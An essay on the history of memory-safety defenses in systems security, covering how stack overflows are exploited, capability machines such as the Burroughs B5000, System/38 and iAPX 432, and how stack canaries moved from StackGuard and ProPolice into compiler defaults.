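# Why industry adopted some academic systems security defenses and neglected others

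## How memory errors are exploited, and what counts as adoption

Systems security is the branch of computer security that deals with software other software depends on, such as operating systems, browsers, servers and compilers. Much of that software is written in C and C++, which give programmers direct control over memory and do not check how they use it. A program in either language can read or write outside the bounds of the intended object, or use an object after freeing its memory. These mistakes are called memory errors, and a program in which they cannot occur has memory safety. An attacker who can trigger a memory error can often take control of the whole program.

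Memory errors are an old problem and still a large one. In *SoK*, Becker, Hollick and Classen (2024) attribute two thirds of the security issues in large code bases to memory errors. According to *A Practical Guideline and Taxonomy to LLVM’s Control Flow Integrity* (2025), memory corruption takes the top three places in a ranking of weaknesses with known real-world exploits.

Researchers have been proposing defenses since the 1960s. Some now run on billions of devices, while others, often stronger in theory, took decades to ship, shipped in a weakened form or never shipped at all. Explaining these different outcomes requires some knowledge of how an attack works, since each defense interferes with a particular part of it. It also requires a clear definition of "adopted", since a defense can be available almost everywhere but rarely used.

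### A worked example

Consider a C function that receives a user's name:

```c
void greet(const char *input, size_t length) {
    char name[64];
    memcpy(name, input, length);
    /* ... print a greeting ... */
}
```

The third line copies `length` bytes of input into a 64-byte array, or buffer. Whoever sends the input chooses its length, and the function doesn't check whether it exceeds 64 bytes.

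The array sits on the stack, the region of memory where a program keeps the working data of every function call in progress. On a 64-bit PC running Linux the stack grows toward lower addresses. As the University of Washington's *Buffer Overflows* (2016) lays it out, the instruction that calls a function first stores a return address, the place in the code where the caller should resume. Beneath that the function may save the caller's frame pointer, a bookkeeping value, and beneath that it reserves space for its own variables. The copy runs in the opposite direction, from the lowest byte of the buffer upward. If the compiler leaves no gaps, an input of 80 bytes has this effect:

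| Bytes of input | What the memory held before | What it holds after the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 64 | The array `name` | The start of the input |
| 65 to 72 | The caller's frame pointer | Eight bytes of the sender's choice |
| 73 to 80 | The return address | An address of the sender's choice |

Nothing visible happens until `greet` finishes. The processor then uses the last eight bytes as the address to continue from and jumps there. Making a program jump to code the attacker chose is called control-flow hijacking.

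Real compilers do leave gaps, so the distance to the return address varies. In a classroom demonstration from Wellesley College, the buffer had only 4 bytes, but the compiler reserved 24. An input of 23 characters, plus the zero byte that ends a string in C, filled the space exactly, and the program kept running. An input of 25 characters reached the return address, and the program crashed. Someone who triggers the bug by accident sees a crash like this, but an attacker overwrites the return address with a working one. This is usually called stack smashing. The term was already programmers' slang in 1996, when *Smashing The Stack For Fun And Profit*, an article on the technique by Aleph One, opened with a dictionary entry for it.

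The same bug still turns up in current systems. In March 2026 the FreeBSD project, which develops an open-source operating system, announced that a routine for checking network packets copied part of each packet into a stack buffer without checking that it would fit (FreeBSD, 2026). *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how an Anthropic language model found and exploited the flaw, which was 17 years old. The buffer had 96 bytes free and the packet could supply 400, so up to 304 bytes could overwrite the stack beyond the buffer. The developer markj fixed the bug by adding a length check (*rpcsec_gss*, 2026).

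### The attack in six steps

*SoK*, a 2013 survey by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, divides the exploitation of memory errors into six steps and places each family of defense at the step it obstructs. The model has held up well, and it fits `greet`.

In step 1, a pointer (a value that holds a memory address) becomes invalid. In step 2, the program reads or writes through it. In `greet`, both steps happen during the copy, at the 65th byte. Defenses that enforce memory safety act at these two steps and, if the enforcement is complete, stop the attack there. They include languages that check array bounds, compilers that add such checks to C, and processors that attach bounds to each pointer.

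In step 3, the bad write changes something that matters, in this case the return address. Operating systems can stop an attacker from overwriting a program's instructions by marking the memory that holds them read-only. They cannot do the same for return addresses, because the program has to write one at every call. Some research systems defend at this step by limiting which objects each write instruction may modify. Often the attacker first corrupts another pointer, then repeats the process from step 1 with access to more memory, so one small error can expose much of a program's memory.

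In step 4, the attacker has to supply the right value, because overwriting the return address of `greet` is of little use unless they know where the desired code is. Address-space layout randomization (ASLR) makes this step harder by loading code and data at unpredictable addresses.

In step 5, the program uses the corrupted pointer when it returns from a function or makes an indirect call or jump, whose destination it looks up in memory. Control-flow integrity (CFI) checks at that moment whether the destination is permitted. A stack canary is a related but narrower defense, a secret value that the function places between its local variables and the return address and checks before returning. An input that runs past the end of `name` to the return address has to overwrite the canary on the way, but a bug that lets the attacker write at a chosen distance from the array can skip over it.

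In step 6, the attacker's code runs. Data execution prevention (DEP) marks data memory as non-executable, so the processor will not run instructions that arrived as input.

The step at which a defense acts affects how much it slows the program as well as how strong it is. A program reads and writes through pointers far more often than it returns from functions, so a defense at step 2 generally has to check much more than a defense at step 5. But it also stops attacks that never reach step 5.

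### Variations on the attack

The overflow in `greet` is a spatial error because the access falls outside the object's bounds. Reads can be spatial errors too. *DualGuard* (2026) gives the example of Heartbleed, a bug that exposed the memory of web servers.

A temporal error is an access to an object after the program has freed it. The memory may now belong to another object, and if an attacker controls that object's contents, the program can use the attacker's bytes as a table of function addresses and jump to one of them. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) puts reads of memory the program has never set in a third category, while *DualGuard* counts them as temporal errors.

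In the oldest form of the attack, the input contains machine instructions, and the overwritten return address points to them. DEP stops this injected code from running. Attackers responded with code reuse, in which they direct the program to instructions it already contains. They may call an existing library function or chain together short fragments that each end in a return instruction, a method known as return-oriented programming. Szekeres and colleagues conclude that no policy can stop code reuse at step 6, because the processor is running the program's own legitimate code, so defenders have to stop the attack at an earlier step.

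A data-only attack corrupts a program's data without causing any jump that the programmer did not intend. Suppose a program stores whether the current user is an administrator in a variable next to a buffer. An overflow that changes the variable from false to true gives the attacker an administrator's powers. CFI does not stop this, as Becker and colleagues note, and neither does DEP.

An information leak is a memory error that reveals data, and it matters chiefly because several defenses depend on secrets. One leaked address can be enough to defeat ASLR, and an attacker can write a leaked canary back in place. Szekeres and colleagues list six exploits from 2011 and 2012 that combined leaks with return-oriented programming to get past both ASLR and DEP. In three of them, the attacker overwrote the recorded length of a string and then read memory past its end. Five of the six used a scripting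 language such as JavaScript, which let the attacker work out addresses on the victim's machine during the attack.

### Mitigation and re-architecture

Canaries, ASLR, DEP and CFI are mitigations, which make a bug like the one in `greet` harder to exploit but don't remove it. When a mitigation detects an attack, it normally ends the program. Szekeres, Payer and colleagues (2014), in a magazine version of the survey, point out that a programmer who fixes the bug by hand can make the program reject the bad input and continue, while an automatic check can only terminate it. An attacker who fails to take over a server may therefore still cause an outage.

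Re-architecture changes the language, the hardware or the structure of a program so that a whole class of bugs disappears or can do little harm. A team might rewrite `greet` in a language that checks bounds, or move it to a processor whose pointers carry their bounds. It might also split the program so that the part that handles untrusted input cannot access anything valuable. This last approach, sandboxing, is not among the six steps because Szekeres and colleagues count an attack as successful once the attacker's code starts to run, and a sandbox only begins to matter at that point.

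The distinction is useful but imprecise. A compiler that adds complete bounds checks to old C code requires no rewriting, yet it is meant to provide the same guarantee as a safe language. Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of random inputs to make it crash, and static analysis, which examines code without running it, fit neither category because they find individual bugs for people to fix. Re-architecture also doesn't always remove the whole class of errors. Carlini and colleagues report an out-of-bounds write in a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language. This kind of software keeps customers' machines apart in a cloud data center. The error was in a part of the code where the language lets programmers handle raw pointers.

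### What a defense costs

Overhead is the extra running time that a defense causes. If a task takes 100 seconds without the defense and 107 seconds with it, the overhead is 7 percent. The figure depends heavily on the task. Extra checks barely slow a server that spends most of its time waiting for a disk or a network, but they slow a benchmark that keeps the processor busy much more. Szekeres and colleagues observe that some proposals look good mainly because their developers measured the first kind of program. They also warn that their own comparison uses numbers reported by developers, who tested on different machines and with different sets of programs, so a gap of a few percentage points between two papers means little. Some defenses also need extra memory to store bounds or other records.

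A defense is source compatible if it can protect existing source code without edits. It is binary compatible if protected code still works with unprotected libraries, including old ones whose source code may be lost. Developers also need to be able to build each library separately. Some stricter defenses must analyze a whole program at once to work out which accesses are legitimate, and this works poorly for libraries that hundreds of programs share.

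A false positive is an alarm or crash when nothing is wrong. Compatibility problems can cause one. Suppose a compiler keeps the bounds of each pointer in a separate table, and an unprotected library changes a pointer without updating the table. The next use of that pointer is legal, but the check compares it with stale bounds and stops the program. A false negative is an attack that gets past the defense. Defenses that depend on a secret always have some chance of a false negative, because an attacker can guess the secret.

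### Stages of adoption, and coverage

Szekeres and colleagues recorded deployment as a tick or a cross. The history makes more sense with five stages.

1. Published: a paper or a public posting describes the defense.
2. Usable prototype: people other than its inventors can obtain it and run it on real programs. Many defenses never got this far. Several of the tools that Szekeres and colleagues compared were not publicly available.
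3. Opt-in: a mainstream compiler, operating system or processor includes the defense, but someone has to switch it on.
4. Default: the defense is on unless someone switches it off.
5. Impossible to switch off: the system applies the defense to every program and offers no way around it.

Years can pass between stages. Researchers published CFI in 2005, and *Twenty years later* (Houy and Bartel, 2024) dates its first integration into the production compilers GCC and LLVM to 2014.

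It also matters who can enable a defense. In these compilers, CFI is an option for the developer, and a phone's owner cannot add it later without the source code. A defense can also be at two stages of adoption on the same machine. In 2013 most Linux distributions randomized the addresses of libraries by default but left the main program at a fixed address, because few developers had built their programs in the relocatable form that full randomization requires.

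Coverage, a separate measure, is the share of programs or libraries on a real system that a defense protects. Researchers usually measure it by inspecting the compiled files. *Virtual Reality, Real Problems* (2025), a study of headset firmware, looked for stack canaries by searching each file for the name of the function that runs when a canary check fails. CFI is harder to detect because compilers do not record it in a file's header, so Houy and Bartel wrote a tool that looks for traces of the checks. It found CFI in about 29 percent of the binaries in Android 13 and in fewer than 1 percent of those in the Linux distributions Ubuntu and Debian.

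Becker and colleagues examined 33 Android system images from seven vendors and found that less than 17 percent of programs and libraries in the recent ones were protected. The two studies used different images and detection methods, which probably explains much of the gap between 17 and 29 percent. On two builds of Windows, only 2.63 percent of files lacked protection, although the Windows scheme in general use is a looser form of CFI than Android's.

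Even these percentages can overstate how well a defense protects programs. Every Android program that Becker and colleagues analyzed relied on at least one unprotected library, and Android's version of CFI allows any indirect call into such a library because it has no list of valid destinations there. A fully protected program can therefore have the same weakness as the least protected library it loads.

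Gaps can also occur inside a single file. FreeBSD compiled its kernel, the core of the operating system, with stack canaries enabled. But Carlini and colleagues explain that the compiler setting it used adds canaries only to functions that contain character arrays, and the buffer in the packet-checking routine was an integer array. The routine therefore had no canary, although anyone who searched for the canary function's name would have counted the kernel as protected.

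## 1961 to 1988: capability computers and bounds-checked languages

The defenses that stop an attack earliest, at the bad read or write itself, are among the oldest. In 1961, 35 years before Aleph One's article on stack smashing, the Burroughs Corporation introduced a computer that checked array bounds in hardware. Over the next two decades, other designers built much more protection into their machines, but their designs did not become standard. Slow speed only partly explains why, even for Intel's iAPX 432, the slowest and best known of these machines.

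### Descriptors on the Burroughs B5000

The Burroughs B5000 ran programs written in high-level languages such as ALGOL and COBOL, and its users had no access to assembly language. *Capability-Based Computer Systems* (Levy, 1984) treats it as a forerunner of the capability machines and explains how its memory worked in the chapter *Early Descriptor Architectures*.

A program's memory consisted of segments, blocks that each held one logical unit, such as a procedure or an array. For each segment, the program had a descriptor, a word that recorded the segment's address and length. If a program tried to read element 70 of a 64-element array, the processor compared 70 with the length in the array's descriptor before adding it to the segment's address, and the read was blocked. The processor made this check as part of computing an address, so programmers did not have to write it.

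Besides protecting memory, descriptors let the operating system move a segment or keep it on a magnetic drum until a program needed it. Such a scheme did not always include hardware bounds checks, however. A computer that Rice University began to develop in 1959 recorded the length of each block in much the same way, but its hardware never compared an index with that length, leaving the check to software.

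### How a capability works

A B5000 descriptor gave the location and size of a segment. A capability also specifies what its holder may do with an object, and the holder can pass it on but cannot forge it. Dennis and Van Horn (1966) introduced the term in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*, which describes a hypothetical supervisor program for computers that many people use at once. They argued that a computation on such a machine should have access only to what someone has authorized.

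In their design, each computation has a list of capabilities, or C-list. Each entry locates one object and lists the operations the computation may perform on it. For a segment of memory, the permissions can be execute, read, execute and read, read and write, or all three. The entry also shows whether the computation owns the object. An owner may delete the object or give others access to it.

A program names an object by its position in the list. Suppose entry 3 allows a program to read a table of prices and entry 4 allows it to read and write a file of orders. The program can read word 20 of object 3 but cannot write to it. It cannot reach the payroll, because no entry refers to it and so the program has no number to name it by. In C, by contrast, a program can treat any number as an address and try to use it.

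All of this depends on keeping programs from writing their own capabilities. *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures*, another of Levy's chapters, compares two ways to do so. A system can store capabilities in separate segments that ordinary instructions cannot modify, as in a C-list, or it can attach a hidden tag bit to each word of memory, showing whether the word belongs to a capability. Tags let programmers mix capabilities freely with other data, but they need special memory. In 1974 the researcher Robert Fabry predicted that tags would eventually prevail. A decade later Levy found that most designers had still chosen separate segments. CHERI, the main capability design of the 2010s and 2020s, uses tags.

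Working machines followed within a few years. Levy describes the Plessey 250 as the first capability system on the market and the CAP computer as the first successful capability hardware from a university. Maurice Wilkes and Roger Needham ran the CAP project at Cambridge, where the Computer Laboratory built the machine and its operating system. CAP could address 16 capability segments directly, so an instruction needed only a few extra bits to identify the segment. Small reductions like this mattered because every memory access involved a capability.

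### The commercial exception

IBM brought capabilities into ordinary business computing with the System/38, which it announced in 1978 and delivered in 1980. According to Levy's chapter *The IBM System/38*, the company aimed it at transaction processing and databases, and at first offered only two programming languages, COBOL and RPG III.

A System/38 pointer took up 16 bytes, or four words, and each word had a tag bit that programs could not see. When a program stored a pointer with one of the proper instructions, the hardware set all four tags. If any other instruction changed part of the pointer, the hardware cleared the tag on the affected word and the pointer stopped working. An overflow like the one in `greet` could therefore destroy a pointer but not replace it with one the attacker chose.

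The design also dealt with temporal errors. IBM gave each segment an identifier that the system never reused, so a program that used a pointer to a deleted object got an error and could not reach whatever had since moved into the same memory.

Taking access away from someone who already holds a capability is harder, because copies may be anywhere. IBM let an object's owner choose between two kinds of pointer. An authorized pointer contained the access rights, which made it fast, but the owner could not revoke it. When a program used an unauthorized pointer, the machine looked up the user's rights, which took longer but let the owner change them at any time.

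IBM could do all this because it controlled every layer. Compilers for the System/38 produced an intermediate language, which the operating system translated into lower-level code that users never saw. This let IBM move functions between software and hardware from one model to the next without breaking customers' programs. Levy expected the System/38 to become the most widespread machine of its kind, at least for a while, but noted that its commercial languages did not demand much of the design.

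### The Intel iAPX 432

In a more ambitious effort, Intel set out in 1975 to build a processor with many of the functions of Hydra, a research operating system from Carnegie Mellon University. The result, the iAPX 432, reached the market in 1981. According to Levy's chapter *The Intel iAPX 432*, the design and layout of its three chips took more than 100 person-years.

On the 432 everything was an object, including running programs and the processors themselves. A program reached an object through a 32-bit capability, which Intel called an access descriptor. It held access rights and two 12-bit numbers. To read one byte of an object, the processor might have to make four references to memory:

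1. It fetched the access descriptor.
2. It used the first number to find an entry in a central directory, which gave the location of a table of objects.
3. It used the second number to find the object's entry in that table, which recorded the object's address, length and type.
4. It read the byte, provided that the byte lay inside the object and the rights allowed the access.

A conventional computer with virtual memory also looks up addresses in tables, and Levy considers steps 2 and 3 comparable to that work. The 432 stored the results of recent lookups in small caches, so it could often skip those steps.

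The machine also guarded against use of an object after its memory had been freed. It recorded how deep in the chain of procedure calls each short-lived object had been created, and blocked copying of the object's access descriptor into memory that would outlive the object. When the procedure returned and its objects were freed, no pointers to them remained.

Every procedure call created a new context object, which defined what the procedure could access. On early prototypes a call took 300 microseconds. Intel later reduced this to less than 100, mainly by preparing the context objects in advance.

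The 432 sold badly, and universities and customers had just over 100 systems by 1983. *The complex history of Intel i960 RISC* (2023) describes the 432 as arriving years late and running more slowly than the 8086, which Intel had designed as a stopgap until the 432 was ready. On small benchmark programs, the 432 took 10 to 20 times as long as the VAX 11/780, a minicomputer of the time. Robert Colwell, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, wanted to know why the 432 was so slow.

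### Where the time went

Colwell used Intel's simulator, which recorded what the processor did in every cycle. *Instruction Sets and Beyond* (Colwell, Hitchcock and colleagues, 1985) reported the first results. In 1988 Colwell, Edward Gehringer and Douglas Jensen published a longer analysis, *Performance Effects of Architectural Complexity in the Intel 432*. Smotherman's summary, *Intel 432 (1975-1985)*, includes the 1988 paper's main estimates.

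| Source of delay | Estimated effect | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Weak Ada compiler | 25 to 35 percent of throughput lost | 1988 |
| Poor choices in the instruction set | 5 to 10 percent of throughput lost | 1988 |
| Waiting for memory | 25 to 40 percent of the processor's time | 1985 |
| Waiting for the instruction decoder | 3 percent of the processor's time | 1985 |
| A protected context for every call | One benchmark would run 20 percent faster with an unprotected call where appropriate | 1985 |
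| The 432's style of object orientation, after repairs and improvements | Two to three times the running time | 1988 |

The rows overlap, so they do not add up to a total. The first four have little to do with protection. Intel expected customers to use Ada, but its Ada compiler did almost no optimization and often computed the same slow-to-compute expression twice. The processor had no data cache and no registers for local data, so it had to access memory repeatedly, and it had only 16 pins to carry both addresses and data. Instructions could start at any bit and ranged from 6 to 321 bits long, which slowed decoding.

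Repairing the compiler and the instruction set would have made the 432 less than twice as fast, even by the higher estimates. The 1988 analysis therefore also covered additions such as data registers, wider buses and a cache for access descriptors. With all of these changes, the 432's form of object orientation would still have slowed it by a factor of two to three.

Colwell concluded that the Intel 432's performance was "dominated, in large part, by artifacts and not by concepts". Cantrill (2008), in *Revisiting the Intel 432*, admires Colwell's paper but thinks it proves that the concepts caused the artifacts, since the object model took up so much of the chip that Intel had to leave out caches and registers.

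Colwell and colleagues treat giving every call its own protected context as a choice by Intel's designers that others could have made differently. But Levy traces the separate environment for each procedure back to Dennis and Van Horn, so the designers were following a theory that slowed down calls.

Cantrill's argument is less convincing for the address cache, which had only four entries. In 1995 postings that Smotherman reproduces, Colwell said he had found no evidence that Intel shrank it to save space. The simulations also did not support the computer designer Gordon Bell's claim that complicated addressing made the 432 slow. But all of these results come from small programs, because the simulator could not easily handle large ones. Intel had designed the 432 for large systems with many cooperating processes, and it passed messages between processes much faster than equivalent software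 did.

### Were capabilities too slow?

At the time, Levy thought that addressing through capabilities probably had no inherent disadvantage over conventional virtual memory, given caches and other fast internal storage. But *Object Based Computing And The Ada Programming Language* (1985) reported that existing systems took much longer to work out addresses even with caches, and that copying a single capability on the 432 required 2 to 12 memory references.

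These views conflict less than they appear to, because the article describes the machines of 1985 and Levy describes what a better one might do. Later designs support Levy on one important point by storing an object's bounds in the pointer itself, so the processor does not have to look them up in a table. The 432 is therefore weak evidence of the minimum overhead of a bounds check. It shows the combined overhead of checking every access, creating a protected environment for every call and treating the whole computer as a collection of objects, all on the chips of 1981.

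The 432 was a disaster because it was badly executed, but a better version would probably still have struggled. Few buyers would accept half or a third of the speed for protection they had not asked for, and they would also have needed new software. The System/38 avoided this comparison because IBM sold it as a complete business system, and its customers did not choose it for its speed on small benchmarks.

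### Hoare's customers and the spread of C

Bounds checks did not require special hardware. In the early 1960s Tony Hoare designed a version of ALGOL 60 for the British computer maker Elliott Brothers, which delivered the compiler in 1963. The design's first principle was that no program should make the computer "run wild". Whenever a program used an array, the compiled code compared every index with the array's declared upper and lower bounds.

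Years later the company asked its customers whether they wanted an option to switch off the checks so that finished programs would run faster. *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, Hoare's Turing Award lecture of October 1980, reports that they unanimously said no, because they already knew how often such errors occurred in production runs and how disastrous an undetected one could be. Hoare was dismayed that language designers and users still had not learned this, and remarked that other branches of engineering would long since have made such neglect illegal.

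Hoare's story is limited evidence. He gave no figures for the number of customers or the time the checks took, and the customers already had the checks and had seen them catch mistakes. They were also worried about wrong results, not attackers. But the story does show that some users thought the protection was worth the extra running time, even on computers far slower than those of 1980.

C users had no such choice. Dennis Ritchie developed the language at Bell Labs in the early 1970s, and it spread with the Unix operating system, which was largely written in it. An ALGOL array had declared bounds that the compiler could check, but a C function often receives only an address, like `input` in the `greet` example, with no record of where the object ends. The compiler therefore could not simply add Elliott's checks.

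As more software was written in C, hardware designers began to build for it. Colwell and colleagues note that researchers at Berkeley designed the instruction set of RISC I, an influential experimental processor of the early 1980s, specifically to run C efficiently. They also point out that a new computer benefited greatly if compilers and operating systems for it already existed, as they did for a small version of the VAX. Buyers of the 432, by contrast, had to start again with a new operating system and an unfinished Ada compiler. Meanwhile, the growing stock of C programs ran on machines that did not check bounds.

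## 1988 to 2014: stack canaries, from research patch to compiler default

C's lack of bounds checks became a public problem on the evening of November 2, 1988, when a program now known as the Morris worm began to spread among Unix computers on the Internet. *The Internet Worm* (Spafford, 1989) explains how the worm used a stack overflow to attack fingerd, a service that answered requests for information about a computer's users. Fingerd read each request with `gets`, a C library function that never checks whether the input fits the buffer. The worm sent 536 bytes, which overran the buffer and replaced a return address with one that pointed back into the input, where the worm had placed instructions that opened a command shell. This worked only on VAX computers; on Sun machines the same input crashed the service. The worm also guessed passwords and abused a debugging feature in a mail program,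 so a defense against overflows would have slowed it but not stopped it.

Programmers responded by patching the affected software. Spafford noted that experienced C programmers knew functions like `gets` were dangerous but kept using them, and that the forthcoming C standard would include them. Nearly a decade passed before a research group offered a practical way to protect programs with undiscovered bugs.

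### StackGuard

Crispin Cowan's group at the Oregon Graduate Institute had a partial precedent. Alexander Snarskii had written integrity checks for the stack into FreeBSD's C library by hand, in assembly code. Cowan, Pu and colleagues (1998), in *StackGuard*, got the compiler to add such checks to every function, with a patch to gcc of fewer than 100 lines. A protected program works as follows:

1. When the program starts, it chooses a set of random 32-bit numbers, one for each function.
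2. On entry, a function writes its number, the canary, next to the return address.
3. Before returning, the function compares the canary with the original number. If they match, it returns normally.
4. If they differ, the program reports the attack and exits, because an unknown amount of its memory may already be corrupt.

The procedure adds seven instructions to each call. The called function executes all of them, so protected code runs with unprotected libraries, and nobody has to edit the source.

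Later versions replaced the random number with a constant, the terminator canary. Its value, 0x000aff0d, consists of four bytes at which C's string functions tend to stop: a zero, a line feed, the value -1 and a carriage return. Even an attacker who knows this value may be unable to write it, because `strcpy` stops copying at the zero and `gets` stops at the line feed. But a terminator canary would not have protected the `greet` function from the first section, because `memcpy` copies every byte it receives.

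A second version of StackGuard, MemGuard, prevented changes to the return address instead of detecting them. It made the page of memory containing the address read-only and checked every attempt to write there. Since a function's variables sit on the same page, ordinary writes to them became about 1,800 times slower. A faster variant used the Pentium processor's four debugging registers to watch the four most recent return addresses. Cowan and colleagues proposed running a service with canaries and restarting it under MemGuard after an attack.

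The group tested both versions against real exploits for eight programs, most of which ran as root, the Unix account with unrestricted access. Canaries stopped six of the attacks. The other two, on SuperProbe and Perl, did not touch a return address. They failed only because StackGuard had shifted the layout of memory, and adjusted versions succeeded. MemGuard stopped the SuperProbe attack but not the one on Perl. Two of the eight bugs became public after the group had built the compiler, which is good evidence that StackGuard could stop attacks on unknown bugs. But apart from the two adjusted exploits, the attackers had not designed their code to get around a canary.

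The overhead depended mostly on how often a program called functions:

| Task | Canary | MemGuard, registers only | MemGuard, read-only pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call to a tiny function | 69 to 125% | 5,400 to 8,800% | 123,800 to 174,300% |
| Indexing 37,000 lines of C with ctags | 80% | 1,100% | 46,000% |
| Compiling ctags with gcc | 7% | 214% | 5,100% |

An overhead of 80 percent would have ruled out general use, but Cowan and colleagues wanted to protect only privileged programs, which used little processor time. In a 1999 post to Bugtraq, a security mailing list, Cowan reported almost no measurable overhead for the Apache web server. The test ran over a 10-megabit network, so the server spent most of its time waiting. Cowan acknowledged this but said the test was realistic because large network services work that way.

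### Newsham's objection

Cowan had announced StackGuard on Bugtraq on December 18, 1997, before presenting the paper. Tim Newsham (1997) objected the next day that it protected only the return address, and gave examples of what remained exposed. In one, a program stores the user's identity beside a 10-byte buffer, takes on root's powers to read a file, and then restores the stored identity. An overflow changes the stored identity, so the program keeps powers it should have given up. In another, the overflow changes a pointer, and the program's next write through it can alter any four bytes in memory. In a third, an overlong user name spills into an array that holds a command the program is about to run. Newsham also described how an attacker might get a program to reveal its canary. He preferred to fix the bugs themselves, but granted that such defenses would "buy time until attackers get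 more sophisticated".

Cowan (1997) conceded the main point the same day. StackGuard stopped most of the attacks from the past year's Bugtraq posts that Cowan had been able to obtain and test, and the rate of new overflow reports was not falling. It would also alert people to bugs they could fix. A program chose new canaries each time it restarted, so even 4 billion guesses would not guarantee success. In a second reply (1997), Cowan admitted that the random numbers came from an ordinary library function seeded with the time of day, and that an overflow elsewhere might overwrite the table of canaries.

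Newsham and Cowan hardly disagreed about the facts, but Newsham judged StackGuard by how much of the whole problem it solved, while Cowan judged it by how well it stopped the exploits then in circulation. Theo de Raadt (1997), the leader of the OpenBSD operating system project, pointed out in the same discussion that a compiler could defeat Newsham's first example by storing the variables in a different order, though he did not believe in solving such cases one by one.

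### Bypasses, ProPolice and Microsoft's /GS

Attackers became more sophisticated. In May 2000 the online magazine Phrack published *Bypassing StackGuard and StackShield* by Kil3r and Bulba. A later paper also called *StackGuard* (Wagle and Cowan, 2003) cites it for attacks that write directly to the return address without touching the canary. One countermeasure is to XOR the canary with the return address, so that changing either makes the check fail. A 1999 version of StackGuard did this, but later versions dropped it.

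Richarte (2002), in *Four different tricks to bypass StackShield and StackGuard protection*, found a simpler gap. StackGuard placed the canary between the return address and the saved frame pointer, the bookkeeping value beneath it. An overflow could therefore change the frame pointer and leave the canary intact, and the attacker could gain control when the calling function returned. (StackShield, the other tool in the title, kept a second copy of return addresses, an early form of shadow stack.)

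By then Hiroaki Etoh of IBM's Tokyo Research Laboratory had released a stronger design, ProPolice (Etoh, 2000). ProPolice put the canary below the frame pointer and moved arrays next to the canary, with all other variables at lower addresses. Because an overflow runs toward higher addresses, it could no longer reach the stored identity in Newsham's first example or the pointer in the second. ProPolice also copied vulnerable arguments to a safer place. One array could still overflow into another, so Newsham's third example would still have worked.

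At Microsoft, Louis Lafreniere and Phil Lucido built a similar feature into the Visual C++ 2002 compiler as an option called /GS. Brandon Bray (2002), a member of the compiler team, wrote that Microsoft had invented /GS independently. Cowan (2002) doubted this, replying that it would have required being "astonishingly ignorant of the literature". David LeBlanc (2002), who had credited StackGuard in a Microsoft book on secure programming, knew nothing about how the compiler team had worked, and the public exchange did not settle the question.

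| | StackGuard 2 | /GS in 2002 | ProPolice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | Terminator constant | Random, combined with the return address | Random |
| Protects the saved frame pointer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Moves arrays next to the canary | No | No, added in 2003 | Yes |
| Functions protected | All | Those with string buffers of more than 4 bytes | Those with character arrays above a minimum size |

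Microsoft limited the number of protected functions because it thought developers would refuse a noticeable slowdown. Its white paper *Compiler Security Checks In Depth* (2002) put the overhead at no more than 2 percent in most cases. Bray estimated that /GS protected 40 to 60 percent of vulnerable functions. When the security firm Cigital publicized an attack much like Newsham's second example, Bray answered that two-stage attacks were rare and that Microsoft had never meant /GS to stop them.

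The company nonetheless kept improving /GS and switched it on by default in the next major version, code-named Whidbey. Microsoft's *Security improvements to the Whidbey compiler* gives two reasons for the change. Software should be secure by default, and anyone who switched the checks off would now leave a trace in the build logs, where an auditor could find it. Microsoft was already compiling Windows, Office and its other software with /GS, so it had tested the feature on a huge amount of code before making it the default for customers.

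### How OpenBSD and gcc took it in

OpenBSD's developers had concentrated on finding and removing bugs, but after several security errata in June 2002 they decided to make the remaining bugs harder to exploit as well. *The story of Propolice*, on the site OpenBSD stories, recounts that Federico Schwindt came across Etoh's patch and de Raadt insisted that it work on every processor family OpenBSD supported. Another developer, Miod Vallat, gave Etoh access to a collection of old machines, including a VAX, and Etoh fixed one fault after another. The developers added ProPolice to OpenBSD on December 2, 2002, and enabled it by default.

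De Raadt (2003) explained on Bugtraq why OpenBSD chose ProPolice over StackGuard. ProPolice reordered variables, ran on many processors and had an eager author, whereas StackGuard had been tied to Intel processors. He had also repeatedly asked Cowan whether StackGuard had ever uncovered ordinary bugs, and Cowan had said no. ProPolice soon exposed many such bugs, including two overflows in OpenBSD's kernel.

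Integrating ProPolice into OpenBSD was harder than the finished product suggested. When a user asked how the new protections would affect installing software, de Raadt answered, in *recent security changes in openbsd* (2003), "Zero", apart from a workaround for the editor Emacs. But the day after ProPolice was added, Vallat had found that it broke a calculator program on one type of processor. The project had found and fixed at least 26 bugs in ProPolice, according to a 2004 OpenBSD slide, *ProPolice/SSP*. Few research groups could have done this work alone, because finding the bugs required an entire operating system.

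Meanwhile, gcc still included neither StackGuard nor ProPolice, though both had been written for it. Etoh first submitted ProPolice in November 2000. By the following May, Etoh (2001) reported in *gcc stack-smashing protector (for gcc-2.95.3)* that people were using complete protected versions of FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux without trouble. According to OpenBSD stories, gcc's developers mostly disliked the patch. They preferred work on bounds checking and thought ProPolice changed too much of the compiler.

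Wagle and Cowan argued for StackGuard at a gcc conference in 2003, noting that Microsoft had already made a similar feature standard. Their account also helps explain why gcc's developers were reluctant. Changes inside gcc had twice forced the StackGuard team to rewrite its patch completely. The newest version still miscompiled a function in the C library, and the team had not finished assigning the copyright to the Free Software Foundation, gcc's sponsor.

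In May 2005, Richard Henderson of Red Hat ended the impasse by posting a new implementation to GCC's mailing list for patches. Etoh's IBM patch had to keep stack addresses in a special form while the compiler optimized the program, so it interfered with many of the compiler's later stages. GCC 4 had a new internal representation of programs, which let Henderson arrange all the variables at the start without changing the later stages. His patch added 757 lines, compared with 3,197 for IBM's. Henderson (2005) said that his version followed ProPolice "logically" but was a complete rewrite. His Red Hat colleague Ulrich Drepper (2005) called IBM's patch "problematic at best". Nobody objected this time, and GCC 4.1 included the option in February 2006, eight years after the StackGuard paper.

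gcc's developers therefore accepted the idea once someone who knew the compiler well had made it cheap to maintain. Running time had not been the main obstacle. A contributor can walk away from a patch, but the people who maintain a compiler have to keep it working through every later redesign.

### Why an incomplete defense spread

Canaries spread even though detailed instructions for bypassing them were public by 2002, largely because they had little overhead and were easy to adopt. According to OpenBSD's slide, a kernel with a canary in every function took 1.3 percent longer to build the system. Protecting only functions with character arrays probably added less than 1 percent. Wagle and Cowan put the slowdown from a gcc patch with complete bounds checks at 10 to 30 times. Developers who used canaries had to recompile their programs but not change them, and old libraries continued to work.

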